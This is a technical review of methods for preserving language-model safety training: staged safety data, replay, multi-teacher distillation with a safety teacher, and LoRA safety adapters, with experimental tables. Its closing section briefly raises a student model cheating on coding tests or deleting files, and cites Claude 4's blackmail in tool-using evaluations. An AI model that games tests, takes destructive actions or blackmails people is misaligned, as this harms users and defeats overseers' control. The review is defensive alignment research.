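In some runs, Sam and colleagues inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful content. Their search method, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to produce the tag next. With SafeBeam, models that had seen tagged text from the start of training gave the fewest harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests. A linear classifier could also separate safe from harmful text most accurately using these models' internal states. The earliest start therefore made models best at recognizing harm, but their answers without SafeBeam were not the safest.

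An earlier start also means more safety data, but if only quantity mattered, the earliest start would have done best on every test, and it didn't. Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data may interfere with learning basic features of language. Their error estimates for harmful answers come from repeated sampling, not repeated pretraining, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The result fits the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that documents added late gave most of the benefit. It shows no sign of the lasting damage that a poor early start caused in the critical-period experiments. In all these runs, though, the safety data was mixed with ordinary text, so the study tests when to add safety data, not whether to give it a separate stage.

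### Replaying earlier data

If safety training comes first, later training can erase it. One remedy is replay, which mixes examples from the earlier stage into the later one.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested replay in small networks that chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the first phase, the rewards imitated human judgments, and in 60 of the 144 situations only following the rule earned a reward. In the second phase, only completing the task earned one. The networks met each situation about 139 times in the first phase and 21 times in the second. Networks with full replay drew their training batches from everything they had seen, while the others used only the newest observation. All took the same number of training steps.

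One type of network learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Without replay, it broke the rule more than 99% of the time after 3.5 exposures per situation in the second phase. With full replay, it broke the rule 12% of the time at the end, close to the 13% of its experience in which breaking the rule was rewarded (21/(139 + 21)). Replay diluted the new signal but didn't block it, and a longer second phase would have raised the violation rate further.

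The other type of network was trained with RL to repeat its own rewarded actions. It always broke the rule after 10 exposures without replay, but never broke it with full replay. This type of network settles on whichever action has earned the reward more often, so 21 exposures could not outweigh 139.

Replay also preserves unwanted behavior. When the task-only phase came first, the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 steps with human rewards. Without replay, its violation rate fell below 10% within about 30 steps.

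*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) studied replay in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model was fine-tuned on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Without replay, both models answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning than before, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last.

They then added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The replay set contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained one version of the model to imitate these answers and another to match the original model's logits on them, which works much like a KL penalty. The figures are average changes from the original Mistral model, in percentage points.

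| Replay method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original model | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Imitation made the model safer, but it also led the model to refuse harmless requests that were chosen to sound dangerous. Matching the original model mostly preserved its behavior, including its tendency to answer many harmful requests. Combining the two losses reduced the needless refusals but lost some of the safety gain. Scores on the three tasks barely changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

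Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often lack its original safety data. In *GR-SAP*, the model generates substitute examples, and the requests are then filtered and the answers revised. Replaying safety examples still mixes them with other training data, so the weak safety signal can still be crowded out. In the experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, safety examples made up only 9% of the mixture.

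### One teacher for each domain

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation separates learning a skill from combining it with others. It works as follows:

1. The developer makes several copies of a starting model and trains each on one domain with RL. These specialists become the teachers.
2. Another copy, the student, receives prompts from all the domains and writes its own answers.
3. The teacher for the prompt's domain reads the student's answer and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it.
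4. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

For token $y_t$ in an answer to prompt $x$ from domain $d$, the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \pi_d(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_d$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose the student starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 60%, and the safety teacher gives that word 1%. The signal is log(0.01/0.60), or about −4.1. The teacher provides this signal even when all the student's answers earn the same reward and GRPO would provide none.

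The specialist still has to learn to refuse, so the problem of rewards that never vary still occurs, but in the specialist's own training run, where the developer can add SFT or raise the learning rate without affecting mathematics or code.

*MOPD* (2026) compared this method with mixed RL, RL on one domain after another, fine-tuning on fixed answers, and merging the specialists' parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, distillation scored highest overall, 5.5 points above the next best method on a normalized scale. It closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the student and the teacher in every domain. Training was stable only with teachers that shared the student's starting model. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, among others, have adopted the method.

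A student that is larger than its teachers may be held back by copying them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the teacher only to amplify the part of the student's own reward gradient that lies along the direction in which RL changed the teacher. With four small teachers for logic and puzzle tasks, a student twice their size reached their level in 55% fewer updates than mixed RL needed and then surpassed them. This version would not help with a safety reward that never varies, because the gradient from that reward is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

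### How the imbalance returns

All the teachers' corrections still update the same student, so some domains can dominate again. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, code and instruction following. The figures are test scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
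| Separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 |
| Mixed RL | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Merged specialists | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Distillation, unbalanced | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Distillation, balanced | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

Without balancing, distillation did worse than mixed RL, mainly because answer lengths differed across domains. Instruction-following answers averaged 409 tokens and answers in the other domains about 10,500, so instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss. Gao and colleagues fixed this by weighting each domain's tokens so that the three domains had equal shares of the loss. This raised the average by 1.17 points, almost entirely by improving instruction following.

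The domains' influence then diverged again because the signal from a teacher shrinks as the student approaches it, and the student caught up with some teachers sooner than with others. With equal token shares, instruction following's estimated share of the total update fell from 48.7% to about 9% within 25 steps, while code's rose from 39.6% to 63.8%.

Trying to cancel this drift by giving more weight to domains with small signals made matters worse. The extra weight went to domains the student had nearly mastered, which shrank their signals further and raised their weights again, until training collapsed at step 74. Gao and colleagues instead gave more weight to the domains with the largest remaining gaps. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, because several updates used the same batch of answers. With all three changes, distillation recovered 83.4% of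 the specialists' average improvement, up from 35.6%.

Disagreement between teachers seems to have mattered less. The highest probability from any teacher was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the average score. This doesn't rule out interference, because teachers can agree on a token while their domains' gradients conflict elsewhere in the network.

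Gao and colleagues didn't include a safety domain. One made up of short refusals would probably have the same length problem as instruction following. Allocating training by the gap between student and teacher could also neglect safety, because a student that matches its teacher on familiar requests has a small average gap even if it fails badly on a few unusual ones.

### Results with a safety teacher

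Su and colleagues did include a safety teacher in their experiment with models that judge other models' answers. The figures are percentage accuracies on the safety parts of the benchmarks.

| Starting model and benchmark | Safety specialist | Mixed RL | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RM-Bench | 96.1 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RewardBench 2 | 84.7 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
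| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, RewardBench | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, RewardBench 2 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 70.2 |

The distilled student beat mixed RL in all five rows and the specialist in four. Distillation also did less harm to performance in other domains. When Su and colleagues added safety to a mixture of mathematics and code, average accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.96 points with mixed RL and by 0.97 with distillation.

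Balancing the domains also mattered. When Su and colleagues stopped correcting for the larger number of mathematics tokens, safety accuracy fell by 2.5 points and code accuracy by 3.4, while mathematics accuracy hardly changed. This supports the idea that a model learns less from a domain with few tokens, although the test changed safety's weight rather than removing the other domains.

The advantage over mixed RL may have causes besides separating the domains. Su and colleagues also gave the teachers written criteria for judging each domain, which raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and helped safety most. Training the specialists also used computation that the mixed model didn't receive.

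*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used distillation to make an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model's own answers safer. The teacher was a model of the same size that had been pretrained with safety data. Both also received standard safety training afterward. Later fine-tuning raised the student's rate of harmful answers by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for an ordinary model that had received only the standard safety training. The student gained much of the teacher's durable safety without its poor general performance, averaging 48.2% on general tests compared with the teacher's 27.4%. Shang and colleagues also transferred safety to larger Llama models by aligning their vocabulary with the teacher's. The same-origin requirement in *MOPD* may therefore not apply to every kind of distillation.

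### Safety in its own parameters

LoRA's small added matrices, $B$ and $A$, leave the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ might have 8 rows. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on 4,000 refusals of harmful requests and no general data. It compared them with models that had all their parameters trained, either on the same refusals or on the refusals plus 12,000 general examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test, and then accuracy on MATH-500 problems.

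| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 10.0 |
| All parameters, safety data | 0.1 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| All parameters, safety and general data | 16.3 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 45.6 | 7.2 / 12.6 |

In all three models, LoRA was safer than full training on the mixture. It also preserved mathematics far better than full training on refusals alone. But the advantage was limited to SFT. With DPO on Qwen, 29.4% of harmful requests still succeeded with LoRA, compared with 16.0% when all the parameters were trained on safety data. The comparison also didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, on which replaying refusals did so much damage.

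The proposed explanation is that the LoRA update responds to different input directions from the main ones the original matrix uses, so it barely changes the output for ordinary inputs. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with those of the original matrix. The largest cosine between them was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions would be about 0.04, so a low value is easy to get by chance. The update could also still interfere in the thousands of directions that weren't compared.

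LoRA updates can be added as new attacks appear. After three rounds, each covering new types of attack, the attack success rate on Llama had fallen from 18.3% to 1.5%, with no loss in mathematics performance. The experiments didn't cover reasoning models or RL.

### What separation costs

Separate teachers require more training. Gao and colleagues' recipe needs three RL runs before distillation, and a developer who improves one specialist has to distill again. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids a separate specialist by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, with a prompt that encourages safety. This requires much less training, but the teacher can be only as safe as the prompt makes it.

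When safety training has its own stage, the result depends on the order of the stages. Early safety training needs protection from later training, but leaving it until last can damage other skills, as happened when all the parameters were trained on refusals. Developers also need to test safety again after each new round of fine-tuning, because the effect on safety depends on the task.

The most serious drawback is that the model may learn safety separately from the tasks where it needs it. Most multi-teacher systems choose the teacher by the prompt's domain label. If a coding task gives the student a chance to cheat on its tests or delete someone's files, only the coding teacher scores the answer. A coding teacher trained only on passing tests might even reward the cheating. Claude 4's blackmail in evaluations with software tools shows how much such a gap in coverage can matter.

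A developer could send some coding and agent prompts to the safety teacher, but that teacher may be worse at those tasks, and the student would copy its mistakes too. The alternative is to include safety rewards when training the coding teacher, which brings back the competition between rewards, though only within one domain.
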